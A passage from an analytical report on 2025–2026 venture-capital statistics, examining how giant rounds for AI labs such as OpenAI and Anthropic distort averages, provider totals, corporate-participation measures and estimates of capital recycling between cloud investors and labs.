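| Q4 2025 | 218 | $99.4bn | $456m | 1.3 |
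| Q1 2026 | 250 | $244.3bn | $977m | 1.1 |
| Q1 2026 without OpenAI | 249 | $122.3bn | $491m | 1.3 |
| Q3 2026 | 299 | $149.2bn | $499m | 1.25 |

This method is crude because a few very large rounds largely determine each average. Still, the change since 2022 is clear. At 250 mega-rounds a quarter, an exponent of 1.7 implies a round of $122 billion or more less than once a century, while an exponent of 1.25 implies one about every seven years.

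So a power law can accommodate OpenAI's round, but only one with a much heavier tail than the market had four years earlier, which means the market has not always been this concentrated. In Stanford's own series, too, the ten largest US deals took 38.9% of the money in the first three quarters of 2025, far more than in any earlier year since 2015. The model also treats each deal as an independent draw from the same pool, which is doubtful when the same two labs keep raising money and several of the same suppliers fund both.

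Even if deal sizes follow a power law, the mean is still unreliable. With an exponent close to 1, the average of a few thousand deals depends heavily on whether one giant deal closes before the end of the quarter. That is a good reason to publish the median alongside the mean.

### The second and third quarters

The rest of 2026 offers a natural test, because the giant rounds became rarer. Anthropic's $65 billion was the only one in the second quarter, and the third had nothing comparable. The providers' totals fell accordingly:

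| Provider | Coverage | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Three quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CB Insights | World | $285.5bn | $212.9bn | $187.2bn | $698.3bn |
| Crunchbase | World | $297bn | About $212bn | $159bn | $679bn |
| KPMG | World | $330.9bn | Not included | $170.9bn | Not included |
| PitchBook-NVCA | US | $267.2bn | About $145.5bn | $98.4bn | $515.8bn |

CB Insights' second-quarter figures come from Crowdfund Insider's *Mega-Rounds Claim Over 80% of Q2 2026 Funding* (2026), and its third-quarter figures and nine-month total come from Kommersant. Crunchbase's first-quarter figures come from CryptoRank (2026), which republished Crunchbase's article, and its third-quarter figures come from International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). Crunchbase's second-quarter figure is calculated from the 25% fall that International Business Times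 reports for the third quarter. KPMG (2026) published its first-quarter figure in April, and its third-quarter figure comes from Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). The US figures for the third quarter and the year so far come from NVCA (2026), and the US second-quarter figure is the half-year total of $412.7 billion minus the first-quarter figure.

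The rows don't add up exactly because the providers revise earlier quarters. CB Insights' three quarterly figures, as first published, sum to $685.6 billion, almost $13 billion less than its nine-month total.

Newspapers have quoted both Crunchbase's figure of $679 billion and CB Insights' figure of $698 billion as the world total for the first three quarters. Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026) correctly attributes the $679 billion world total to Crunchbase in its main text, but the summary above the article calls it the US total.

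A single entry may account for about half of the difference between the CB Insights and Crunchbase totals. CB Insights has OpenAI raising $10 billion in the third quarter, the largest deal of that quarter, and $132 billion over the nine months. Crunchbase's largest third-quarter rounds were $5 billion each, for Databricks and Safe Superintelligence, a young AI lab. OpenAI had not closed a new round by then, but SoftBank's second $10 billion instalment fell on 1 July. CB Insights had already entered that instalment in the first quarter, so it very likely counted the money twice. Without the extra entry, its total would be $688.3 billion, about $9 billion more than Crunchbase's.

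The two providers also define startups differently. Their third-quarter figures for AI are close, at $103.3 billion for CB Insights and $102 billion for Crunchbase, but their totals differ by $28 billion, so nearly all of that gap lies outside AI. For example, CB Insights includes $2.2 billion for Liverpool FC, a football club founded in 1892, in its list of the largest European raises.

Without the two labs, the direction of the market changes. CB Insights' headline total fell by a third between the first and third quarters. Excluding everything it recorded for OpenAI and Anthropic, funding rose by a third:

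- First quarter: $285.5 billion − $152 billion = $133.5 billion
- Second quarter: $212.9 billion − $65 billion = $147.9 billion
- Third quarter: $187.2 billion − $10 billion = $177.2 billion

The rise is consistent with Crunchbase's count of companies that raised $1 billion or more in a quarter, which went from 14 to 16 and then to a record 27 in the third quarter. Those 27 companies took about a third of that quarter's money. Funding had shifted from a few giant rounds to a larger number of smaller but still very large ones.

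The US trend depends on which rounds are removed. Without the two labs, the total falls from $115.2 billion to about $80 billion, then rises to $98.4 billion. The first-quarter figure is high because it still includes xAI's $20 billion and Waymo's $16 billion. If every round above $15 billion is removed, the total rises from about $79 billion to $80 billion and then $98 billion. Either choice is defensible, so an analyst who picks the deals to remove after seeing the data can get a slump or a steady rise. It's better to fix a rule in advance and apply it to every quarter.

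AI's share of CB Insights' world total also seemed to fall sharply, from 79% in the first quarter to 70% and then 55%. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the share was 56%, 57% and 53%. CB Insights' *AIming high* (2026), a July newsletter, raised the first quarter's AI funding from $226.2 billion to $237.6 billion, which would lift the 56% to about 61%. Even so, most of the apparent cooling came from the two labs raising less money, not from investors losing interest in AI startups.

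### Better ways to summarise the market

Several other statistics are less affected by a giant round, but each has a drawback. The table compares them using CB Insights' global data. The means for deals under $100 million come from subtracting mega-rounds from both the total funding and the number of deals of known size.

| Statistic | 2025 | Q1 2026 | What it hides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean deal | $23.5m | $66.3m | How much of the increase comes from one deal |
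| Median deal | $3.1m | $4.0m | How much money there is above the midpoint |
| Number of deals | 8,383 a quarter | 6,599 | The size of every deal |
| Mean of deals under $100m | $8.7m | $10.2m | Companies whose rounds have grown past $100m |
| Mega-rounds' share of funding | 65% | 86% | Whether the share reflects 250 rounds or one |

The median round size would be the same if OpenAI had raised $122 million instead of $122 billion. A founder can use it to see what a normal round looks like, but it is useless for judging how much money the industry is taking in. A deal count gives OpenAI's round the same weight as a $500,000 seed round, and it depends on how thoroughly the data provider searches for small deals.

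The mean of deals under $100 million is a kind of trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the extremes. A conventional trimmed mean drops a fixed percentage of deals, such as the top and bottom 5%, so it doesn't need a dollar threshold, which inflation would erode. But with 4,300 deals, the top 5% is about 215 deals, including many ordinary late-stage rounds. Trimming only the top 0.1% would drop four deals and remove most of the distortion. No trimmed mean can be multiplied by the full number of deals to get the total invested.

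A separate series for mega-rounds seems the most useful of these, as long as the provider publishes dollars and not just shares. PitchBook and NVCA describe the share of US deal value in rounds under $100 million as compressing "consistently and sharply", from 43.8% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025 and 12.5% in the first half of 2026. The share fell because total deal value grew enormously, while the dollar value of these smaller rounds barely changed. They came to about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which is a quarterly average of roughly $24 billion in 2024 and $26 billion since.

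Worldwide funding outside mega-rounds has been even steadier. Subtracting mega-rounds from CB Insights' total leaves between $38 billion and $43 billion in every quarter from the second quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026. Over those fourteen quarters, the headline total ranged from $66 billion to $285 billion.

Although the total held steady, the number of deals fell by about a third over the period, so fewer companies shared the same money. Some startups also left the group because their rounds had passed $100 million. But there is little sign that the labs' rounds took money from smaller startups. Stanford suggested in 2025 that the largest deals were probably not diverting funds from others, since much of the money came from big technology companies.

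## Whose money is it, and does counting it as venture capital mislead?

Stanford's suggestion depends on who paid for the largest rounds, and the published statistics on this are easy to misread. Databases usually record which investors joined a round but not how much each one put in. PitchBook therefore uses a participation measure, which counts the full value of a round toward each type of investor that joined it. A contribution measure would count only the money each type supplied.

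Suppose a robotics startup raises $100 million, with $60 million from venture funds, $30 million from a hedge fund and $10 million from a chip maker. The corporate share of the round is 10% on the contribution measure and 100% on the participation measure. The venture funds' and hedge fund's participation shares are also 100% each, so the three shares add up to 300%. The participation figures would be the same if the chip maker had put in $90 million.

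### What the 89.9% means

According to PitchBook and NVCA's *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), deals with a corporate investor made up 89.9% of US deal value in the first quarter of 2026 and 23.4% of the number of deals. The 89.9% includes the full value of each of those deals, not just the money corporations supplied. By the same measure, private equity firms had a share of 89.0%, asset managers 85.0%, governments and sovereign wealth funds 27.0%, and other nontraditional investors (backers that are not venture funds) 79.0%. The five shares add up to about 370%, even without venture funds, because a deal with several types of investor counts in full toward each. OpenAI's round was 46% of US deal value, so it added 46 percentage points to the share of every investor type that joined it.

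The 23.4% also covers only deals whose investors PitchBook knows, according to a chart title in PitchBook and NVCA's *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). It can't be a share of all 4,594 deals in the quarter, because that would mean 1,075 deals with a corporate investor, and there were only 1,072 such deals in the whole first half of the year. In that half, corporate investors joined 21.1% of deals with known investors but only 11% of all recorded deals.

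Journalists often report the total value of deals that corporate investors joined as if those investors had contributed all of it. Axios (2025) described corporate investors as "contributing to nearly half" of US deal value from 2014 to 2024. Huxiu put a PitchBook figure for AI deals, 87.9%, under a heading that called corporate investors the biggest backers. Yet the same article warns that its figures for a sample of 25 venture firms count full round sizes, not the amounts the firms invested.

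Some sources wrongly credit venture firms with all the money invested in venture deals. In a Fortune newsletter headline, Garfinkle (2026) says American venture firms invested the whole $412.7 billion of the first half of 2026. NVCA (2026) likewise stated in a press release that "U.S. VC firms" closed $320 billion of deals in 2025, although the release later mentioned the hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds and corporations that also invested.

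### How much did corporations actually put in?

By the disclosed figures, Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion and Nvidia promised it $30 billion, so corporations accounted for at least $80 billion, or 30%, of the first quarter's $267.2 billion total. This counts promised money at full value, as PitchBook does.

Corporate investors joined deals worth $240 billion, or 89.9% of the total. An upper limit on how much of that money was their own is $240 billion minus the amounts known to have come from others, which are the $3 billion that individuals put into OpenAI through their banks and at least $15 billion of Anthropic's $30 billion February round. SoftBank's $30 billion should also be subtracted if SoftBank doesn't count as a corporate investor.

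| Corporate contribution, Q1 2026 | Without SoftBank | With SoftBank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest possible | $80bn (30%) | $110bn (41%) |
| Highest possible | $192bn (72%) | $222bn (83%) |

The upper limits are unrealistic because they assume that corporations supplied all the money in nearly every other round they joined. If corporations supplied a quarter of the money in those rounds, which is only a guess, the total would be about $102 billion, or 38%, without SoftBank and about half with it. Microsoft's undisclosed investments in both labs, and Nvidia's in Anthropic, would raise both figures.

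NVCA wrote that corporations "aren't funding the majority of venture capital" in 2025. That was probably right for that year, when the participation figure was 57.7%, but we can't safely assume the same for early 2026.

The two measures can differ widely. In Anthropic's May round, hyperscalers supplied 23% of the money, but the participation measure attributes all of it to corporate investors.

### Where does SoftBank belong?

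Analysts disagree about how to classify SoftBank, and the choice moves the estimates by 11 percentage points. Aranca's *Quarterly Spotlight Corporate Venture Capital Deal Analysis* (2026) lists SoftBank with Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia as a strategic investor in OpenAI. Peter Walker, who runs the data team at Carta, a maker of share-register software for startups, calls SoftBank "its own whole thing" in *OpenAI Raised 110 Billion Is That Really Venture Capital* (2026).

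SoftBank Group could reasonably be counted as either a corporate or a financial investor. It is a corporation, so its direct purchase fits PitchBook's corporate category. It also works with OpenAI on data centres, and it borrowed at least $20 billion of the money instead of raising it from limited partners. But investing is SoftBank's main business, and it stands to gain mostly from a rise in the value of its OpenAI shares, whereas Amazon and Nvidia also gain a very large customer.

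SoftBank is a nontraditional investor. It seems best to show SoftBank's money on a separate line when measuring how much of the labs' funding comes from their suppliers. The participation measure doesn't help here, because OpenAI's round counts as a corporate deal with or without SoftBank.

### Why venture funds didn't run out of money in 2025

In 2025, US startups raised $320 billion, while US venture funds raised only $67 billion from their limited partners, the least in nine years. Yet the funds' dry powder, the money limited partners have committed but the funds have not yet invested, barely changed. According to NVCA, it was $295.9 billion at the end of 2024 and $299.3 billion a year later.

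NVCA's explanation is that much of the money never passed through a venture fund. Nontraditional investors joined about 30% of deals, but those deals were worth $265 billion, or 83% of the total value. They led or were the only investors in deals worth $148 billion. From this, NVCA estimates that they supplied at least $80 billion and probably more than $100 billion, between a quarter and a third of all the money. Sovereign wealth funds alone supplied an estimated $25 billion. Ten years earlier, they might have invested that money through venture funds, and it would have counted as fundraising.

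This explanation is sound but doesn't fully reconcile the figures. If dry powder rose by $3.4 billion in a year when funds raised $67 billion, the funds drew down only about $64 billion. But NVCA also reports that limited partners paid $72.6 billion into funds in the first three quarters, or about $97 billion at an annual rate.

| 2025, US | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money from US venture funds | $64bn | $97bn |
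| Money from nontraditional investors, by NVCA's estimate | $80bn | $100bn |
| Total explained | $144bn | $197bn |
| Left unexplained, out of $320bn | $176bn | $123bn |

Several things could explain the gap. PitchBook classes growth-stage funds as private equity and leaves them out of its venture fundraising figures, but it counts the deals they join. Private equity investors took part in deals worth $180.7 billion in 2025, and NVCA doesn't name them among its nontraditional investors. The US fundraising total also leaves out foreign venture funds, although about a third of the venture investors active in US deals that year had headquarters abroad. Funds can also reinvest proceeds from earlier sales. Finally, NVCA's $80 billion estimate may be too low, since NVCA itself calls it conservative.

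The dry powder figure is uncertain. The *Yearbook* chart showing $299.3 billion is dated 30 June 2025, while PitchBook and NVCA's first-quarter report gives $278.5 billion at the end of September. Dry powder may therefore have fallen somewhat, which would mean that venture funds supplied more of the money, but a fall of that size would close only a small part of the gap.

The mismatch between venture fundraising and deal value grew in 2026. Funds raised $72.4 billion in the first half, while deal value reached $412.7 billion, or 5.7 times as much, compared with 4.8 times in 2025. The fundraising figure is a later and higher count than the $62.4 billion in GamesBeat's summary.

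### Is it venture capital?

NVCA counts these rounds but treats 2025 as two markets, and says "the confusion comes from adding them together." Its web summary of the *Yearbook* (NVCA, 2026) describes an AI market of roughly $220 billion, fuelled by corporations and sovereign wealth funds, and a market of roughly $100 billion for everything else, which had a normal, healthy year.

That is a helpful way to read the total, but NVCA draws the line in two places. Sometimes it separates AI from other industries, and sometimes it separates rounds of $100 million or more from smaller ones. The two divisions give similar totals, which hides the fact that they contain different deals. NVCA's figures allow a rough breakdown by both:

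| 2025, US | Rounds of $100m or more | Smaller rounds | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | $180bn | $42bn | $222bn |
| Other industries | About $35bn | About $63bn | About $98bn |
| Total | $215bn | About $105bn | $320bn |

Round size separates the ordinary venture market from the market for large rounds better than industry does. AI companies raised about 40% of the money in the smaller rounds, and some of the large rounds went to companies outside AI, although NVCA implies that they were all AI deals when it refers to a "$215 billion AI overlay".

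Even the size of a round is an imperfect guide to who funded it. Crossover investors are asset managers, hedge funds, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds that also buy into private companies. They joined only 37% of mega-rounds in the first three quarters of 2025, down from 60% in 2021, according to the *Q3 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2025). This was partly because the biggest venture firms had raised funds large enough to finance mega-rounds themselves. A typical mega-round is still much closer to traditional venture investing than OpenAI's.

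Walker goes further than NVCA and doubts that OpenAI's round is venture capital in the usual sense. He argues that the money "was not siphoned off from regular startups" and that OpenAI and a few others have in effect created new capital markets for themselves. He makes an error that doesn't affect this argument, giving the three investors' contributions as $30 billion each, or $90 billion in total. Amazon promised $50 billion, which brings the total to $110 billion.

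Walker's reasoning is persuasive for Amazon and Nvidia. If Amazon hadn't invested $50 billion in OpenAI, it would probably have built more data centres or kept the cash, and it certainly wouldn't have put the money into thousands of seed rounds. The reasoning is less persuasive for sovereign wealth funds and other financial investors, who could have chosen a venture fund or a different startup. Walker wrote about a round funded entirely by three large companies. His description fits Anthropic's 2026 rounds less well because investment firms led them.

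One argument for counting the rounds as venture capital is that they fit PitchBook's definition, which covers equity investments in startups from an outside source and explicitly includes corporate investors. OpenAI is a private company that sold new preferred shares, and the buyers can lose their money. Deals with a corporate investor already made up about 49% of US deal value in both 2016 and 2021, and they reached 80% in the first half of 2026. The data has always included such deals, so removing them now would make new figures inconsistent with earlier ones.

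Excluding corporate money would also be hard. Removing every round with a corporate investor would exclude Anthropic's May round, even though venture and growth funds led it. Removing only the corporate investors' contributions would require knowing amounts that companies often don't disclose. And anyone who excluded Amazon's purchase would have to decide whether to exclude a $5 million investment by a drug company's venture arm too.

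The case for counting these rounds is convincing as a measure of how much equity private companies raised, but it doesn't justify describing the total as money that venture firms invested. PitchBook could keep the rounds in its data and avoid most of the confusion by publishing the known size of each corporate investment next to the participation figures.

### Do the giant rounds crowd out other startups?

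Crowding out would mean other startups raised less than they would have without the giant rounds. Nobody can observe that directly, but fund allocations, deal counts and first financings give some indication.

Venture fundraising looks worryingly concentrated. Five firms took 73.1% of the money that US venture funds raised in the first quarter of 2026. Only 101 first-time funds finished raising money in 2025, down from 457 in 2021 and the fewest since 2007. From 2021 to 2025, the number of investors worldwide who backed US startups in their first round fell by 47%, from 8,715 to 4,610.

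But much of this began before the labs' largest rounds. The number of first-time funds had already fallen to 240 in 2024. NVCA attributes the decline mainly to limited partners getting too little money back. Between 2021 and 2024, they paid about $160 billion more into venture funds than they received. A pension fund in that position has less to invest with a new manager, whether or not OpenAI is raising money. The big firms also do a lot of early-stage investing. GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records thanks to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz had made 74 seed, Series A and Series B investments in 2026 by 11 June.

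Sources differ on whether the number of venture deals is rising or falling. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports a worldwide fall for the first nine months of 2026. PitchBook and NVCA count 9,646 US deals in the first half of the year, 18% more than half the 2025 total of 16,348. Geography may explain some of the difference, and counting methods probably matter too, because PitchBook estimates how many deals it will learn about later.

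The number of first financings, in which a startup raises venture money for the first time, is the best evidence against crowding out at the early stage. The highest annual count in PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* is 5,722, in 2021. PitchBook and NVCA estimate 5,674 for the first half of 2026 alone, a pace of more than 10,000 for the year, but much of that estimate is deals PitchBook hasn't yet recorded. Without them, GamesBeat projects nearly 6,000 for the year, which would still be a record. It credits AI coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with making companies cheaper to start, so the labs may have increased the number of startups looking for money.

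A higher venture capital total doesn't prove that new companies are raising enough. Worldwide seed funding fell about 11% from a year earlier to $2.6 billion in February, the same month that OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo raised $156 billion (Lazarus, 2026, *February was the biggest month in venture history*). One month of seed data is weak evidence, though, because small rounds are often added to the databases late.

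Crowding out is more plausible among older startups. Crossover investors joined US deals worth $325.1 billion in the first half of 2026, more than double the figure for all of 2025, but the number of deals they joined fell to its lowest level since 2019. PitchBook and NVCA believe this has hurt growth-stage companies that used to rely on crossover money to go public. These investors have a fixed amount to invest and can choose between Anthropic and a mid-sized software company. The fall in deals could also reflect doubts about software companies' prospects, which might have put investors off even if the labs had raised nothing.

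### Who can be misled

Much of the $412.7 billion was in rounds that an ordinary venture fund could hardly have joined, so the total could mislead a pension fund that uses it to judge the size of the market open to venture funds when deciding how much to invest in them. Venture funds' own strategies also now differ widely. Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan, in a commentary in the second-quarter *Venture Monitor*, compares concentrated investing in frontier AI companies to private infrastructure finance, and contrasts it with funds that spread their money over many early-stage startups. Concentrated AI investing is therefore a poor benchmark for a pension fund that wants a diversified early-stage strategy.

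The total also distorts estimates of how long the funds' uninvested money, or dry powder, will last. NVCA divides dry powder by all 2025 deal value and gets 0.9 years, or 1.2 to 1.5 years after adjusting for nontraditional money. But funds seem to have drawn $64 billion to $97 billion a year, and at that rate the same dry powder would last between three and nearly five years. An investor who believed the shorter estimates might expect a funding shortage that isn't coming, although small funds with little left to invest could still run short.

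**Founders judging the market.** A founder doesn't necessarily need a corporate backer, even though corporations were involved in 89.9% of deal value. In the first half of 2026, nontraditional investors of every kind took part in only 16.7% of pre-seed and seed deals. The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars* (2026) puts their involvement across the whole market at 91.9% of deal value and concludes that the money is "increasingly not venture money". This may be true of the dollars, but most new companies will still raise money mainly from venture funds and individuals.

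Most founders never had a chance at Amazon's $50 billion, so expecting them to get a share of the record total is the opposite mistake. Garfinkle's headline continues "Almost none of it is trickling down", as if venture firms had held $412.7 billion and decided to spend it on a few companies. The comparison can still hurt other founders because, as International Business Times points out, investors judge them against the pace set by the companies raising the most.

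**Governments comparing national AI investment.** The OECD estimates AI venture investment by country using deal amounts from the data company Preqin, according to its methodological note, *Preqin data*. It leaves out sales of existing shares because that money goes to another investor, not to the startup. It states no such exclusion for corporate investments, so a country's total can include the full amount of a giant lab round.

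A few such rounds can greatly change a country's share of venture funding. By Lazarus's figures, US companies took 92% of worldwide venture funding in February 2026, compared with about 59% a year earlier. Without OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo, the US share was about 55%. Most of the change came from these three companies, but a European minister who saw only the headline figure might conclude that startups at home had collapsed relative to American ones. The US share also varies by quarter: KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) puts it at 64% in the second quarter ($144.9 billion of $227.4 billion worldwide), down from about 80% in the first.

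Removing the labs from venture statistics altogether would be a mistake for a government that wants to know where frontier AI is being built, since OpenAI's $122 billion will pay for chips and researchers. But even with the labs included, venture data would be a poor measure of this. A $10 billion investment by Google in Anthropic would count as US AI venture investment, while the same amount spent on Google's own AI lab would not. A country whose large companies develop AI in-house will therefore look weaker than one whose companies fund independent labs. The figures are also a poor guide to whose money it is, since SoftBank's $30 billion came from Japan but counts as investment in an American company.

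## How much of the money returns to the investors as revenue?

A venture fund usually gets no money back from a startup until the startup is sold or listed. The startup spends the investment on salaries, rent and suppliers that have no connection with the fund. When Amazon invests in Anthropic, by contrast, Anthropic spends part of the money on Amazon's cloud. Capital recycling, which critics also call circular financing, is the return of an investor's money as payment for its cloud service or chips.

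The early deals required the labs to return some of the money to their investors as revenue. In January 2025, staff at the FTC, the US competition and consumer-protection regulator, reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total, and the labs had agreed to spend "a significant and set amount of investment money" on their investor's cloud, sometimes within a fixed period.

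### One dollar through the books

If a cloud company buys a dollar of new shares in a lab and the lab spends that dollar renting the company's chips, several published figures rise.

| Event | Cloud company's accounts | Lab's accounts | Published figure that rises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lab signs a contract for a dollar of computing | A dollar of backlog (signed orders it has yet to deliver) | A dollar of purchase obligations, in the notes | Cloud backlog |
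| The cloud company buys the shares | A dollar less cash, a dollar more investments | A dollar more cash and equity | Venture deal value |
| The cloud company builds the data centre | Capital spending | Nothing | Capital spending; the chip maker's sales |
| The lab uses the chips and pays | A dollar of revenue, a dollar less backlog | A dollar of costs | Cloud revenue |
| Other investors pay a higher price for the lab's shares | A gain on its own shares | Nothing, unless the investor holds convertible notes | The cloud company's profit |

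Each figure is correct on its own, but the figures overlap, so adding them overstates AI activity. When a lab spends an investor's dollar on that investor's cloud services, adding venture deal value to cloud revenue counts the dollar twice. Adding the labs' compute commitments to the cloud companies' capital spending counts the same data centres twice, because the cloud companies recover the cost of building them through the labs' payments. A cloud company's capital spending also already includes the chips it buys, so adding the chip maker's sales counts those twice.

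The cloud company ends up with both its dollar and the shares, but it has to supply the computing. Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $17.8 billion on cloud sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a dollar of cloud service cost it about 61 cents on average. At that rate, a dollar of recycled investment buys a dollar of shares for 61 cents. The true cost is probably higher, because the labs received large discounts, according to the FTC staff, and because when chips are scarce, another customer would have paid for the chips that a lab rents. If Amazon could have sold the same capacity elsewhere at the same price, the shares cost it the full dollar.

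None of this makes the revenue improper. Under US accounting rules, a seller that pays money to its own customer must deduct the payment from revenue unless it gets something separate that is worth what it paid. Shares bought at a fair price qualify. SoftBank sells no cloud service to OpenAI and invested at the same valuation as Amazon, which is reasonable evidence that Amazon did not overpay for its shares to win the contract.

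### Investments against commitments

The labs have promised their investors far more money than they have received from them. The table compares the two amounts, and its last column gives the money already invested or firmly announced as a percentage of the lab's commitment. This is the largest share of the contract that the investor's money could pay for.

| Investor and lab | Investment | Compute commitment | Investment as share of commitment |
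| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $50bn, of which $35bn is conditional | $138bn | 36% |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About $13bn, plus an undisclosed sum in 2026 | $250bn | 5% or more |
| Microsoft and Nvidia with Anthropic | Up to $15bn | At least $44.9bn, to Microsoft | 33% |
| Google and Anthropic | About $33bn | At least $121.3bn | 27% |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $18bn | At least $110bn | 16% |

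OpenAI's $138 billion consists of its original $38 billion contract and the $100 billion, eight-year expansion that Amazon announced together with its investment. The $250 billion is OpenAI's promise to buy Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, made when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) includes it in a list of signed AI computing contracts.

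The Anthropic minimums come from the amended registration statement for its listing. *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the company's original commitment to Microsoft Azure, made in November 2025, as $30 billion. The minimum is now $44.9 billion, about 50% more. Nvidia has no cloud contract with Anthropic in the table, but it gains when Microsoft buys Nvidia chips to serve Anthropic.

Amazon and Google may still invest more. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's remaining facility at up to $15 billion, available in $5 billion steps. Google's was up to $20 billion, to be reduced by up to $10 billion if Google bought shares alongside the listing, which it did. Including these sums would raise the percentages to 30% for Amazon and about 35% for Google. In the other direction, Anthropic has agreed to buy a further $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity on Google's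 chips between 2028 and 2031, partly from Google.

Every contract is larger than the investment that accompanies it, so an investor could get all of its money back as revenue. But that money could cover at most a little over a third of any of these contracts. Somebody else has to supply most of the cash, so defenders of the deals are right that a cloud company isn't simply buying its own sales.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), as of the November amendment Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, and expected to incur $451.6 billion of that before the end of 2030. That averages about $106 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so it would have to grow by more than half just to cover these obligations.

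The commitments also differ in how binding they are. Anthropic can end its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, though it can also cancel parts of the Microsoft contract that Microsoft fails to deliver. Either side can cancel Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice after early 2027. AIStockWire points out that most of OpenAI's commitments have no published cancellation terms, so an outsider can't tell whether the $250 billion is a firm debt or something closer to a plan.

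### How firm is the 30% estimate?

NVCA's 2026 *Yearbook* describes a loop in which a hyperscaler invests billions in a lab, which then commits much of the money back to the hyperscaler for computing. It cites "industry estimates" suggesting that as much as 30% of AI deal value involves some version of this loop. The *Yearbook* doesn't say who made these estimates, when or how, so readers can only check whether the known deals could add up to that figure.

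US AI companies raised between $209 billion and $222 billion in 2025, depending on the NVCA figure used, and 30% of that is $63 billion to $67 billion. Microsoft and Nvidia pledged up to $15 billion to Anthropic that year. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google about $3 billion from 2023 to 2025. Even if all of that money had arrived in 2025, the total would be $26 billion, or about 12% of AI deal value. This sum omits some smaller investments, such as Nvidia's in other labs, but they are unlikely to add up to another $40 billion.

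Counting the full value of every round a cloud or chip company joined could produce the 30% figure. OpenAI's $40 billion round of March 2025 came mostly from SoftBank, but press reports named Microsoft among the smaller backers. Adding the entire round brings the total to $66 billion, or 30% to 32%. NVCA doesn't describe this calculation, and the match may be a coincidence. Still, the word "involves" suggests a measure of participation, and the 30% makes sense only when read that way.

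The result would be just as sensitive to definitions in the first quarter of 2026, when US AI companies raised $237.3 billion:

- Amazon's cash payment to OpenAI by the end of March was 6% of the total.
- Amazon's full promise to OpenAI was 21%.
- Amazon's and Nvidia's promises to OpenAI were 34%.
- The whole OpenAI and Anthropic rounds were 64%.

The 30% is therefore best treated as a rough upper figure for the 2025 deals that involved some recycling, not as an estimate of how much money went back to the investors.

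### How much has come back so far?

Money is interchangeable, so nobody can say which dollar paid which bill. But one can compare a lab's computing costs with what its customers pay. If customers pay enough to cover those costs, the lab doesn't need its investors' money for computing.

Anthropic's revenue has quickly overtaken its computing costs. In the first half of 2025, Zinner reports, it spent about twice its revenue on computing, so investors must have paid at least half of the bill. A year later, computing costs were 55% of revenue. By Sean's figures, they were 58% in the third quarter of 2026, or $9.9 billion of $17.0 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter and a $567 million loss in the third. Even in the third quarter, revenue covered about 97% of all operating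 costs, including staff.

Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion in the bank, so since its founding it has spent only about $10 billion more than it took in from customers and other sources. Most of what Amazon, Google and the others invested has not come back to them as revenue because Anthropic hasn't spent it.

Anthropic has $70.7 billion of obligations falling due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and it must also pay salaries. If revenue stopped growing, investors' money would have to cover the difference. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts these fixed bills with customers who can leave at any time.

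It is also unclear how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from outside the companies that invest in it. Much of it comes through the cloud companies' marketplaces, where most buyers are presumably ordinary businesses spending their own money. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models for their own products and staff, and that money can return to them as cloud revenue, just as their investments can.

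OpenAI has sent much more money back. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculated that OpenAI paid Microsoft about 81% of its cost of revenue and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs. That is nearly $17 billion, more than the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had committed to OpenAI by the 2025 restructuring. Some of it may have been Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue rather than payment for computing. Customers paid part of the bill, but OpenAI was making an operating loss, so investors, by then mostly ones other than Microsoft, paid the rest. A good deal of the money from SoftBank and the venture funds probably became Azure revenue.

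Amazon will wait longer for revenue from OpenAI. It paid its $15 billion investment in March 2026, but says OpenAI's use of its Trainium chips will only start to build up in 2027. The investment entered the venture statistics at least nine months before most of the related cloud revenue could begin.

The most direct loop does not appear in venture statistics because it is debt. Broadcom leases chips to a subsidiary of Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of the quarterly rent, so it finances all of the rent covered by the notes. The contract, which Rijo found among the exhibits to Anthropic's filing, bars the notes' proceeds from being paid in cash. Interest runs at 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic is in breach, and Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter. At the lower rate, a dollar of rent left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.56.

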